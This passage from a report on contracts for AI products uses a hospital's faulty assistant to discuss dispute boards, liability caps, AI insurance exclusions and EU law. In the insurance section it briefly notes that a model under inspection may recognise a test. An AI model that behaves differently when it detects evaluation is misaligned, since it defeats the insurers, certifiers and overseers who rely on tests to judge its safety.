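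In a 2018 survey for the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, an association that promotes boards, Geoff Smith and Leo Grutters collected 512 decisions and recommendations from 231 projects, nearly all on FIDIC forms. The parties complied immediately with 66% of them. Thirty-two went to arbitration, where arbitrators overturned seven. Glover presents this as 1.4% of all 512, but it is also more than a fifth of the 32 arbitrated. Neither figure is the true error rate, because parties presumably contest the decisions they think weakest, and they also accept some wrong ones when arbitration would cost more than the sum at stake.

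Records kept by American transport departments provide evidence that doesn't rely on the opinions of dispute boards' supporters. A 2002 audit in Florida found that projects with boards finished an average of 11.5 days late (1.84% over schedule), while 60 projects without boards finished an average of 105.3 days late (19.1% over). Costs ran over by 12.12% with boards and 17.89% without. The dollar amounts behind those percentages imply that the projects with boards were much larger, at roughly $14 million against $8 million, so they may also have had better managers. The difference in delay is large enough to take seriously, but boards weren't assigned at random, so the audit cannot show how much of it they caused.

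California's figures are more informative about fairness. Of the 1,182 issues its boards considered, the recommendation favoured the contractor in 48%, the transport department in 37%, and partly favoured each in 15%. The recommendations were not binding. The department accepted 57% of those that went against it, and contractors accepted 44% of those that went against them. Arbitration filings fell from 57 in 1998, before the department made boards compulsory on projects above $10 million, to an average of 17 a year from 2013 to 2017. The losing side rejected about half of the recommendations but rarely went to arbitration, so many losing parties probably used the board's view as a starting point for a settlement.

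Glover concludes that boards work. He was president of the Foundation when he wrote, and he sat on the steering committee of the King's College survey, though he discusses the risk that the Foundation's member surveys attract people who already support boards. In the King's College survey, the companies, which pay for boards, were less positive than the individuals, many of whom earn fees from them. Of the individuals, 86% found boards very or extremely useful for avoiding disputes, compared with 46% of the companies. Similarly, 83% of the individuals but only 48% of the companies said they suspected the chair or sole member of bias no more than 10% of the time, the lowest option. Only about 25 companies answered each question, so their percentages are rough.

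Kathleen Harmon, an American academic, received 456 replies to a questionnaire sent to construction professionals in 2002. Of the respondents, 79% thought that a dispute board made a project more likely to finish within budget, but 86% had never lowered a bid because the contract included one.

Many parties remove the board before work starts. In a study of how Chinese firms use FIDIC's forms, covering 454 projects in 74 countries, Yuting Chen and colleagues found that parties deleted or amended the clause on dispute boards more often than any other. Cost is one reason. A speaker quoted in BCLP's *FIDIC 2017 two years on* said that employers and contractors often won't agree to pay for a standing board. In the King's College survey, 26% of companies had considered a board and decided against it, and most of those cited the expense. Results from projects that kept their boards therefore come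 from parties who were willing to have one, though the deletions don't show that boards fail. A board looks cheap and useful for willing parties, but there is little evidence either way on whether it works with a party that would rather delay.

### Attempts outside construction

There is little evidence on dispute boards in software, the obvious next place to use them. *Why Do I.T. Outsourcing Projects Fail?* (Karamousalidou, 2022) summarises a conference panel on the subject. Zachary Hill, a lawyer, said that even large organisations lack the skills to install complex business software, so they hire hundreds of consultants, and the project can then fail at many points. Kate Vitasek, who studies supply chains, recommended a standing neutral, one trusted expert who joins the contract's governance team at the start and clears up misunderstandings before they grow. The panel offered arguments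 and experience but no figures on results. The King's College survey includes too few IT projects to show how boards perform there.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law published a more general model clause on adjudication that companies can copy into any long-term contract, such as a supply chain agreement (UNCITRAL, 2024). The clause grew out of work on technology disputes. An early draft was meant for businesses with short product cycles, such as start-ups, according to A&O Shearman's *UNCITRAL's new draft model clauses target technology disputes*.

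The clause's procedure is much faster than FIDIC's. If the parties can't agree on an adjudicator within seven days, an authority named in the contract appoints one. The other side has 14 days to respond, and the adjudicator must decide within 30 days of accepting the appointment, or 60 in exceptional cases. Both parties must obey the decision, although either can start a full arbitration on the same dispute. The winner can also ask an arbitrator to decide, again within 30 days, whether the loser has disobeyed. That arbitrator does not reconsider the merits.

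In *UNCITRAL's new adjudication clause*, Gilbert (2025) finds this quick second step the most interesting part because boards' decisions are hard to enforce. A board's decision is only a contractual promise, whereas an arbitrator's award is enforceable in most countries under a treaty, the New York Convention. Among the individuals in the King's College survey, 32% said that parties always complied voluntarily with binding decisions, only slightly more than the 26% who said so of recommendations.

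UNCITRAL's clause has two weaknesses for AI disputes. First, the parties by default appoint the adjudicator after the dispute arises, so someone who has never seen the product has a month to understand it. The explanatory notes suggest keeping an adjudicator on call or setting up a board instead, at extra cost. Second, the adjudicator may refuse a dispute that is too complex for the time allowed. A developer could claim that almost any dispute involving a model is too complex, and Gilbert warns of side arguments over whether the adjudicator should have refused. An AI contract should make the adjudicator's decision on whether to refuse final.

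JAMS, an American company that supplies arbitrators and mediators, has had rules specifically for AI disputes since June 2024. Their creators wrote on Mondaq that JAMS was already seeing more such disputes. Wolters Kluwer's *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?* finds them identical in many respects to the company's ordinary rules, with differences over inspecting AI systems, speed and confidentiality. The rules allow up to 75 days after the first conference for exchanging factual evidence and up to 60 more before the hearing, unless the arbitrator extends these periods. An emergency arbitrator, usually appointed within 24 hours, can give urgent orders before the main case begins (JAMS (2024)).

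None of this appoints a neutral person while the product is running. The JAMS rules start with a dispute and end with an award, so they could replace the arbitration at the end of FIDIC's process but not its standing board.

### A board for the hospital's assistant

The hospital group's contract with the integrator and the integrator's contract with the developer should name the same board and let it hear all three companies together. Otherwise, separate tribunals could reach different conclusions about the same update. JAMS can already merge arbitrations that share issues of fact or law, even if the parties differ, and parties to a merged case lose their right to choose the arbitrator.

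Instead of making site visits, the members could meet the three companies every three months, and again before any new model version goes live. They would read the register of faults, look at a sample of the assistant's real answers and ask what the developer plans to change. A nurse's worry about blood thinners might come up as a question at one of these meetings, before any company had a claim to make or defend.

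The deadlines should depend on what is at stake:

| Question | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer keep the old version running while the parties argue? | One member | 24 hours |
| Did the new version meet its minimum score? | One member with technical training | 30 days |
| Who pays, and how much? | One or three members | 84 days |

Under UNCITRAL's notes, an adjudicator making a fast decision may refuse to order something that is irreversible and that money can't put right. On that reasoning, a single board member could order the developer to keep the old version for another month but could not let it delete the only copy.

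In the hospital's case, the independent investigator reports on the cause by 10 August, and the companies have until 7 September to give notice of their claims. Claims can go straight to the board, because the certifier would be judging a version it had passed. If a company refers the dispute on 7 September, the board must decide by 30 November, less than six months after the nurse found the first wrong answer.

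When the customer wins, getting the developer to obey should be easier than in construction. The integrator pays the developer $50,000 a month, so if it had a right to deduct awards from those fees, it could recover $80,000 in less than two months. A developer that wins should not have a right to cut off the service, because patients would lose their answers. It should use a quick arbitration like UNCITRAL's instead. A public hospital may also be slow to obey. One respondent to the King's College survey wrote that government employers contest every decision against them because their staff have no authority to accept a loss of public money before the decision is final.

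### One board per contract, per developer or per sector

In the King's College survey, the most common yearly retainer for a whole board was less than $25,000. If an AI board cost $25,000 a year, that would be 0.5% of a contract worth $5 million a year, which is within the range that about half of the respondents gave for a board's total cost as a share of the project. It would be 1.25% of the $2 million that the hospital group pays the integrator, and more than 4% of the $600,000 that the integrator pays the developer.

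The retainer covers only availability and routine work. Individuals in the survey most often put a member's daily fee between $2,001 and $3,000. At $2,500 a day, three members who each spend ten days on a dispute would cost $75,000, almost as much as the integrator's $80,000 claim. One member would cost $25,000. Small claims therefore need a single member, and small contracts need to share a board.

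Construction contracts have shared a dispute board before. At Hong Kong's airport, one board of six members and a convenor covered about 20 main contracts. It met on site every three months, and one or three members heard each dispute, depending on how complicated it was. According to Jones, the parties referred seven disputes to the board, and only one went on to arbitration.

A developer could offer the same arrangement to all its customers. If 5,000 integrators used its models, 20 board members each received a $25,000 retainer, and 50 disputes a year cost $25,000 each, the total would be $1.75 million, or $350 per integrator. A whole sector could also share a board. At the same rates, if 400 hospital groups kept ten members on retainer and had 30 disputes a year, the cost would be $1 million, or $2,500 per group. That is about 0.13% of the bill for a group that pays $2 million a year for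 its assistant.

| | One per contract | One per developer | One per sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares it | The hospital group, integrator and developer | Every customer of one developer | Every hospital group and its suppliers |
| Cost in the examples | $25,000 a year, plus disputes | $350 a year per integrator | $2,500 a year per hospital group |
| What members know best | This product and its staff | The developer's models | Patients, nurses and medical risk |
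| One faulty update, many customers | Boards may contradict one another | A single finding | A single finding for hospitals |
| Main danger | Companies delete it to save money | Members come to depend on the developer | A general model answers to several boards |

The members' dependence on the developer is a serious problem. In the King's College survey, the most common reason for suspecting bias was a member's relationship with one of the parties, cited by 60% of the individuals and 70% of the companies that answered the question. A developer would appear in every case before its own board, while most customers would appear once, so members who wanted to keep their posts would have a reason to please the developer. The developer should not choose them. An outside body could appoint members for a single term of a few years, and they could be paid from a levy on every customer's bill, so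 that their decisions didn't affect their income.

A single board for all of a developer's customers would be best suited to an update that fails for all of them at the same time. It could decide once whether the new version fell below its minimum score, and each customer would then need to prove only its own loss. But a finding that the version met the minimum can't fairly bind customers who had no chance to argue. The developer would object that every customer could then use a finding against it, while a finding in its favor would bind only the customer who brought the case. A fair compromise is to announce the hearing to all customers, let any of them join, and bind those who do. The others could use a finding against the developer only if they had given notice of their claims before the hearing.

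A sector board would know more about the harm. Whether the answer about a blood thinner was dangerous and whether a nurse should have checked it are both medical questions. The board's members would not depend on any one developer, but they would have to arrange access to each developer's systems separately. If hospitals, banks and schools all used the same model, three boards could reach different views of the same version. That would do limited damage, because an update can be good enough for a bank but not for a surgical ward.

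The sector board looks like the best choice for the hospital group. A board for a single contract makes sense for deals of about $5 million a year or more, where the retainer is small by comparison and the product is complicated enough that it helps to have board members who follow it closely. The developer's board would suit the many low-risk products, such as a shop's chatbot, whose owners would never pay for a neutral of their own.

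### What the members could inspect, and who they would be

A board can't decide whether an update caused the fault if the developer chooses what the board sees. JAMS Rule 16.1 offers a starting point. Under it, the company that owns an AI system makes the system available to one or more experts in a secure environment that the company sets up, and the experts can't remove anything. Few disputes need more access than this, since an expert could rerun the patients' questions there on the versions from before and after the update, as the incident investigator would.

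Because the developer controls the room, an expert has to be sure that the model in it is the one that answered the patients. When a developer releases a version, it could give the board a checksum, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. An expert could recompute the code during a dispute to check that it matches. The integrator's logs and saved copy of the system would show which prompt and settings were in use. If a company refuses access that the contract promised, the board should be free to assume that the missing evidence would have counted against the company.

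Finding members with the right skills is harder than giving them access. Respondents to the King's College survey wanted members who were impartial, available, familiar with the relevant industry and able to interpret construction contracts. For the hospital's assistant, a good panel might contain a lawyer experienced in technology contracts, an engineer who has tested models, and an anaesthetist or senior nurse. People who know advanced models well have often worked for a developer or hold shares in one. Banning all of them would leave too few candidates, so the rules should exclude only people with a current financial interest in a party and require members to disclose past work. JAMS's rules already require arbitrators and parties to disclose financial interests and past relationships.

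One panel's knowledge will also go out of date. According to UNCITRAL's notes, the parties may not know at signing what expertise a later dispute will need. All five members of the Channel Tunnel's board, who included engineers and finance specialists, heard every dispute, but only the chairman and the two members with the most relevant expertise made the decision. A shared board can do the same with a larger pool. JAMS planned a list of technical experts whom arbitrators could appoint, but it had not published one when it described the rules in *Dispute Resolution in the AI Age*, which suggests that finding such people takes time.

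### Secrecy and shared lessons

JAMS's AI rules require the parties and their lawyers to keep both the proceedings and the award confidential, and a protective order covers the evidence automatically. This suits developers and integrators, who want to protect their trade secrets, and hospitals, which want to avoid bad publicity. But if a board finds in secret that a model version gives dangerous advice about blood thinners, the next hospital has to discover the fault, hire experts and prove the case again. The incident warning that a developer must send to affected customers would help, but it would not tell them how much of the blame the board had assigned to the developer.

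A sector board could publish a short notice of each decision, without names, giving the model version, the behaviour, the conditions that produced it and the rule the board applied. Prompts, test data and patients' records would stay private. The board would also keep its informal advice private, because people ask frank questions only if the answers won't appear in public. Public bodies already release some information of this kind. Florida's transport department publishes data on its website about the claims that go to its boards. Glover reports that a 2023 review for Colorado's transport department used this data to count 63 claims from 2016 to 2022.

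Developers will reply that published findings invite more claims, and some customers would indeed never have noticed a loss otherwise. A customer's injured patients might also quote the notice in court. If a developer expected to lose a case, its simplest defence would be to settle before the board decided. That would compensate the customer who complained, but nobody else would learn of the fault. To prevent this, the contract could let the parties keep the settlement terms secret but still require a technical notice whenever the dispute concerned a fault that could injure somebody.

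## Will the party that carries the risk be able to pay?

Even if a dispute board decides that the integrator and the developer caused all of the hospital group's $5 million loss, the hospital group can collect only as much as the caps allow and the companies are able to pay.

### The hospital's loss, cap by cap

Suppose each contract caps liability at a year's fees, as the main developers' terms do, and the hospital was not at fault. The integrator then owes the hospital at most $2 million, and the developer owes the integrator at most $600,000. The hospital bears $3 million of the loss, the integrator $1.4 million and the developer $600,000.

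Excluding indirect loss shrinks these recoveries further. The term has no fixed meaning, so the result depends on the contract's wording. Suppose the $5 million consists of $1.2 million for extra nurses and repeat treatment, $1.8 million of lost income from postponed operations, and $2 million of compensation to patients. If the integrator's contract excludes lost income and compensation paid to others, the hospital recovers only $1.2 million. The developer could then argue that the integrator's payment to the hospital is itself an indirect loss, and would pay nothing if that argument succeeded.

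Negotiated technology contracts often set a higher cap for breaches of data protection duties, and a contract could do the same for breaches of safety duties. The choice of cap matters a great deal:

| Terms in the contracts | Hospital bears | Integrator bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps at a year's fees | $3 million | $1.4 million | $600,000 |
| The same caps, indirect loss excluded | $3.8 million | $1.2 million | Nothing |
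| Safety cap of three years' fees | Nothing | $3.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Safety cap of $5 million in both contracts | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |

If each contract caps liability at a multiple of its fees, the integrator may owe its customer more than it can recover from the developer, because the developer's fee is much smaller than the integrator's. Setting the same fixed cap in both contracts avoids this, but the developer would then risk $5 million for a customer that pays $600,000 a year. If the yearly chance of such a loss were 2%, the risk would cost the developer $100,000 a year on average, and the developer would probably raise its price by about a sixth.

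Caps also weaken any clause that shares a loss according to fault. If the hospital was 30% responsible, its claim falls from $5 million to $3.5 million. That is above the $2 million cap, so it recovers as much as a blameless hospital would. Its fault reduces its recovery only when its share exceeds 60%. If the contract instead applies the percentage to the capped sum, the hospital gets $1.4 million, so the contract should state whether the percentage or the cap applies first.

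Even a generous cap is worth little if the integrator cannot pay. An integrator with $500,000 in the bank may become insolvent if it faces a $2 million claim. The hospital would then normally have to share whatever the integrator recovers from the developer with the integrator's other creditors.

### How construction secures payment

Construction contracts require insurance so that payment does not depend on the contractor's own funds. Clause 19 of FIDIC's 2017 books requires the contractor to insure the works for their full replacement cost plus 15%. The contractor must also insure against injury to other people, damage to their property and, where it does any of the design, its own professional errors. If the contractor lets a policy lapse, the employer can buy the cover and charge it for the premium.

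A performance bond protects the employer when the contractor fails to meet its obligations. A bank or a specialist insurer promises to pay the employer up to a stated sum, often about a tenth of the contract price. Under FIDIC's forms, the employer can withhold all payment until it has the bond, and can claim on the bond if, for example, the contractor has not paid a dispute board's award within 42 days. Some bonds pay on demand, which is quicker, but an employer can abuse them. Others pay only when the employer proves a default.

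The employer also holds back part of each payment, often 5%, as retention money. FIDIC's forms release half of it when the employer takes over the works and the rest after the Defects Notification Period. On a $20 million building, a 10% bond and 5% retention give the employer $3 million to draw on. But the contractor can lose the retention if the employer becomes insolvent. When the British contractor Carillion collapsed in 2018, its subcontractors lost retention money it had held back from them.

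### What would work for a subscription

Cover for injury to others and for professional errors is the easiest to adapt from construction to AI, since neither depends on a building. Insurance of the works is the hardest to adapt, and its nearest equivalent is cover for the cost of restoring lost data, which would have helped PocketOS.

A bond would have to renew every year, because a subscription has no completion date. At 10% of the integrator's fees, it would provide $200,000, or 4% of the hospital's loss. That could still pay nurses to answer messages while the hospital replaced a failed supplier. The bank might ask a small integrator to deposit cash as security, which could cost the firm more than the bond's fee.

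Retention could run on a rolling basis. If the hospital held back 5% of each monthly payment and released it twelve months later, it would hold about $100,000 at any time after the first year. A developer that sells to thousands of customers at a published price is unlikely to run such a scheme, and a credit against future fees would be simpler.

These sums are useful for small failures. Only insurance comes near $5 million, so the hospital's contract should require it:

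> *Illustrative insurance clause.* The Integrator must hold at least $5 million of liability insurance that covers injury caused by the Product's answers, during the contract and for three years afterwards. It must give the Hospital the full policy, including every exclusion, and warn the Hospital within five days if the insurer cancels or narrows the cover. If the cover lapses, the Hospital may buy replacement cover and deduct the premium from the fees.

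### Insurers are excluding AI

An integrator can be less sure of getting that policy than it could two years ago. Most existing business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, a situation insurers call silent cover. As of March 2026, such policies accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and runs the AIUC-1 standard, led the report. Its co-authors include people at the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all of them endorse every claim in it.

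Insurers are now addressing AI explicitly in their policies. ISO, owned by the data company Verisk, writes standard policy terms that American insurers can adopt. Since January 2026 its forms have included exclusions for generative AI, which could remove cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. By September the exclusions were on thousands of general liability policies, as the trade magazine Insurance Business reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Standard forms written by an industry body spread fast, whether they contain protections or exclusions.

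The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion for almost any use of AI in its policies for directors and for professional errors. Regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI, according to a report by The Information cited in Allen (2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, as the paper is titled, proposes four government interventions to build an American market in which insurance speeds up the adoption of AI instead of slowing it. The hospital's interest is slightly different, because it gets a useful warning if no insurer will cover an assistant that advises surgical patients without a nurse.

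Many companies may not know what coverage they have lost. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), an interview on a cyber insurance news site, Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if they take the gap seriously. In *Arising Out of AI?*, an article in the trade magazine Insurance Journal, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new wording. The hospital's case shows why, since the patient's bleeding arose both from the assistant's answer and from a decision to let software advise patients unsupervised. The hospital's malpractice policy is separate from its general liability policy and may have its own exclusion.

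### Who still sells cover

The best public survey of the market is *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors declare no financial interest in the insurers. Three people independently compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public documents up to May 2026. Of the 1,430 combinations, 461 had a discernible public position. Coverage was claimed in 243 of these, excluded in 91 and unclear in 127. A threat counted as covered if the marketing mentioned it, so the share actually covered is probably smaller.

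| Seller | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Model errors and failures of agents | Up to $25 million since January 2026 |
| AIUC | Invented answers, data leaks and copyright claims from agents | Up to $50 million, tied to an AIUC-1 audit |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A supplier's own guarantee of its model's performance | A limit for each guarantee; priced by volume |
| Testudo | AI liability for medium-sized companies | On sale since January 2026 |

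Munich Re's product, which has existed since 2018, fits a contract that limits wrong answers. The integrator guarantees the hospital a maximum error rate, and if the assistant exceeds it, the insurer funds what the integrator owes under the guarantee. Whether the guarantee would also cover compensation for injured patients depends on its wording.

Insurers ask for evidence, including test records and the rules for human review, before they sell this cover. David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps companies recover money from insurers, warns in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) that an insurer can treat statements in an application as warranties and use them to deny a claim. A hospital that wrote "a nurse approves every answer about medicines" could lose its cover if nurses missed some of them.

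Halbreich also explains that policies for professional errors usually cover claims made during the policy period, whenever the mistake happened. Suppose the assistant gives wrong advice in June, the integrator's policy gains an AI exclusion at renewal in January, and a patient sues in March. The integrator may have no cover for the claim, even though it was covered on the day of the mistake. Many of these policies let the policyholder keep the old cover by reporting circumstances that could lead to a claim, which is another reason to report an incident early.

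Deployers are in a weaker position than integrators. Insurers designed professional cover for technology companies around those that supply AI, so many deployers have no cover for financial loss, defamation or leaked data caused by AI, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re in partnership with MIT and Testudo, which sells AI cover. Product liability insurance may cover physical harm caused by AI, which would help with harm to the hospital's patients but not with its lost income.

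### The missing record of losses

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but deployers' AI losses hardly appear in the record so far. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, another Insurance Business article, reports a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that use AI "barely register". This is compatible with Gallagher Re's finding that AI vendors push risk onto deployers. A contract can leave a hospital carrying a risk for years before a loss occurs, and the hospital may then settle quietly or record the loss as ordinary malpractice.

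Lawsuits are also a poor guide to what goes wrong with AI. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared US federal court opinions on AI with a public database of incidents. Intellectual property accounted for about 29% of the opinions, but the closest category of incidents made up only 0.2% of the database. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart among the opinions. An insurer that relied on court records would learn much more about copyright than about failures such as wrong advice to patients.

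Leung and colleagues note that no seller of AI insurance has published claims data that others could use to set prices. A companion study matched their 55 threats to 3,054 public incidents. Seven products cover model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as real data moves away from the training data, but none of those incidents involved it. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent threat in recent years.

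AIUC's own analysis is more encouraging. It estimates that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy for strong conclusions and think the worst incidents are becoming more expensive.

### Could insurers set the safety standards?

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argues that fewer losses let insurers lower premiums and win customers, and that every loss avoided under an existing policy saves them money. One of the institute's researchers also co-wrote the AIUC report, so the two sources are not fully independent.

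Trout and colleagues offer several precedents. In 1894 American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and insurers came to use its mark to decide whether to insure a product. The precedent closest to the hospital's problem comes from anaesthesia. When malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential records of closed claims to write safer practices. Anaesthetists who followed them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment and training must account for some of that.

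The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, is much less hopeful about how insurance affects behaviour. In a comment to the US Treasury (FDD, 2026), it argues that cyber insurance is not improving companies' security, though policymakers have expected it to for decades. Trout and colleagues accept much of this. Cyber insurers kept their data to themselves and competed on price instead of demanding basic protections. They agreed only later to require some of these, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think that earlier agreement might have reduced the wave of ransomware attacks that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021.

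Old claims are also less useful for AI, because the models change within months. AIUC instead sets prices from tests of the product and the maker's safeguards. Nuclear insurers did something similar when they had very little accident data. They estimated one serious incident in 400 reactor-years, which later experience showed to be roughly right, while the estimate in a government report of the time was one in 20,000. But nuclear insurers could send engineers to inspect a reactor. Like a certifier, an insurer of the hospital's integrator cannot inspect the developer's model, and the model may recognise a test.

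Insurers can also avoid a loss by excluding it from coverage, which is cheaper than preventing it. They then have little reason to care whether the product is safe, so insurance can improve safety only for the harms it covers.

### One faulty model, many claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 integrators, each with a 2% chance a year of a $5 million loss. It expects 20 losses a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the yearly bill will be under $175 million in more than 99 years out of 100, and the insurer can set a price with confidence. If all 1,000 integrators use the same model and a bad update harms all their customers at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now faces a 2% chance each year of a $5 billion bill. Few insurers could hold enough money to pay it.

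Real portfolios lie somewhere between these cases. Trout and colleagues report that three developers account for more than 80% of business use of these models, but that developers offer several kinds of model and most product makers keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but does little when a new version seems to work normally while giving wrong answers that nobody has noticed.

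Insurers currently respond by covering less. Trout and colleagues report limits in the tens of millions of dollars and exclusions for large failures at model developers, and they recommend that insurers exclude losses from such failures until they can measure the risk. This leaves a gap where the hospital group needs protection. The integrator could pass its audit, buy $5 million of cover and still have a policy that pays for a faulty prompt but not for the developer's faulty update. The insurer would need logs to show which of the two caused the loss, so it could use the same records that help an investigator to reject the claim.

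Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers one model's failure across many policyholders. They compare six ways to fill the gap and expect them to appear in this order: indemnities from developers, second suppliers, mutual funds owned by the companies at risk, pools shared among reinsurers, bonds that pay out after a defined event, and a government guarantee. Each has an obstacle. For example, developers will not accept unlimited liability for other companies' products, and bond investors need a trigger that everyone can observe, which a slow rise in wrong answers does not provide. A government guarantee usually follows a disaster, as it did for terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One possible design is FDD's plan for federal cyber reinsurance, which includes a minimum total loss before the government pays, a share that insurers keep, a ceiling on public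 liability and a way to recover the money later.

A developer that accepts a higher safety cap will want a limit on the total it can owe for one event. With 500 affected integrators and a $5 million cap for each, a single update could cost the developer $2.5 billion. If the contract limits the total for one event to $250 million, each integrator gets $500,000, less than the $600,000 it could have claimed under the ordinary cap. An integrator negotiating a higher cap should ask what the event limit is and how many customers share it.

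Developers can also reduce the shared loss by releasing a new version in stages. If the developer moves 50 of the 1,000 integrators first and the others a month later, a fault found within the month costs at most $250 million instead of $5 billion. In the hospital's case, the nurse found the fault after ten days. An insurer that covers integrators cannot order a developer to release new versions this way, but it can charge less to integrators whose contracts require staged releases.

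## What can a contract between developer and deployer not settle?

The hospital group's $5 million loss includes $2 million in compensation to patients. The patients did not sign the contracts between the three companies, so the caps in those contracts do not limit their claims. An injured patient can sue any company that is legally liable and collect whatever the court awards. The contracts determine only which company must then reimburse another.

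In the English case *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), the owner of an excavator hired it out with a driver on a trade association's standard form, and the driver's negligence killed a man. His widow recovered damages from the owner. The form made the hirer responsible for the driver's work, so the owner asked the hirer to repay the damages. The hirer relied on a 1977 Act that stops businesses from excluding liability for death caused by negligence. The Court of Appeal held that the Act protects victims and does not prevent two companies from agreeing which of them finally pays, so the hirer had to repay the owner.

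An integrator without enough money to meet its obligations can leave losses with the developer that supplies it, as well as with its customer. If the integrator has promised to cover patients' claims against the developer but has only $500,000, and a court orders the developer to pay an injured patient $1 million, the developer still bears at least half of the award.

### Who counts as the provider under the EU's AI Act

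The AI Act puts most duties for a high-risk system on its "provider", who must manage its risks, document it and have it assessed before sale. A company can become the provider of a system that somebody else built. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways:

| What the company does | Can a contract put the provider's duties elsewhere? |
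|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | Yes |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk | No exception in the text |
| Changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk | No exception in the text |

The first row could apply to a hospital group that only puts its logo in an assistant's chat window. If the assistant counts as high-risk, the hospital group becomes its provider unless the contract leaves the provider's duties with the integrator.

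In the other two cases, a contract can shift the financial loss but not the legal duty. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #20* (2025), a law firm's guide, suggests that deployers seek indemnities for breaches caused by design flaws, but adds that no such agreement overrides the provider's statutory obligations. A regulator would still pursue the company that the Act names.

When a new company becomes the provider, the original provider must help it. The July 2026 amendments specify that the original provider must hand over enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer that sells a general-purpose assistant could therefore use its list of forbidden uses to avoid the duty to help, as well as to shift blame.

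Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires a company that supplies only a model to have a written agreement with the provider of any high-risk system that uses it. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. The Act leaves the price and the liability to the parties.

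In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) argues that the Act's division of duties reflects the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These are close to Bunni's questions about construction risk, so a contract that follows Bunni should seldom clash with the Act, except where the Act has no clear answer.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a case much like the sepsis example of Hopkins and colleagues. One vendor recalibrates a model that scores patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's ward warnings, which depend on those scores, may get worse. Because the first vendor had declared such updates in advance, the change probably does not count as a substantial modification. Nobody has become a new provider, and the Act may not require anyone to reassess the two systems together.

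Another gap arises because Article 25 depends on somebody changing the system's purpose. Schnurr points out that a general-purpose agent connected to a company's systems may start contributing to high-risk tasks, such as ranking job applicants, without anyone choosing to use it for them. Orrick finds a similar gap for modified general-purpose models. If a customer's fine-tuning is too slight to create a new model, neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who must keep the model's compliance up to date. Contracts can fill these gaps by naming who tests the combined system and who updates the documents.

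The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley, postponed Article 25 and the other high-risk rules, so Article 25 will not bind anyone before December 2027.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act deals with regulators and fines. For compensation, the more important law is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and applies through each member state's own legislation. Software counts as a product, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

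Companies cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to injured people under the Directive, so Product Law Perspective (2026) advises businesses to revisit their contracts with customers and suppliers. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full sum from any of them. The company that pays can then pursue the others under national law, and the contract can affect that claim. For example, the Directive allows a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product to agree not to claim the money back from that firm.

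The Directive compensates people, and Freshfields stresses that it does not govern liability between businesses. It could therefore cover the patients' $2 million of the hospital group's loss, but the other $3 million would still depend on the contracts.

Its rule on updates fits the hospital's case. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, but not if the defect comes from a software update within its control. A developer that replaced a model version could not avoid liability by proving that the earlier version was sound.

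Patients would still face two obstacles. First, a manufacturer escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. An AI developer would probably raise this defence for behaviour that nobody foresaw. Second, the Directive's introductory text excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old law, a newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

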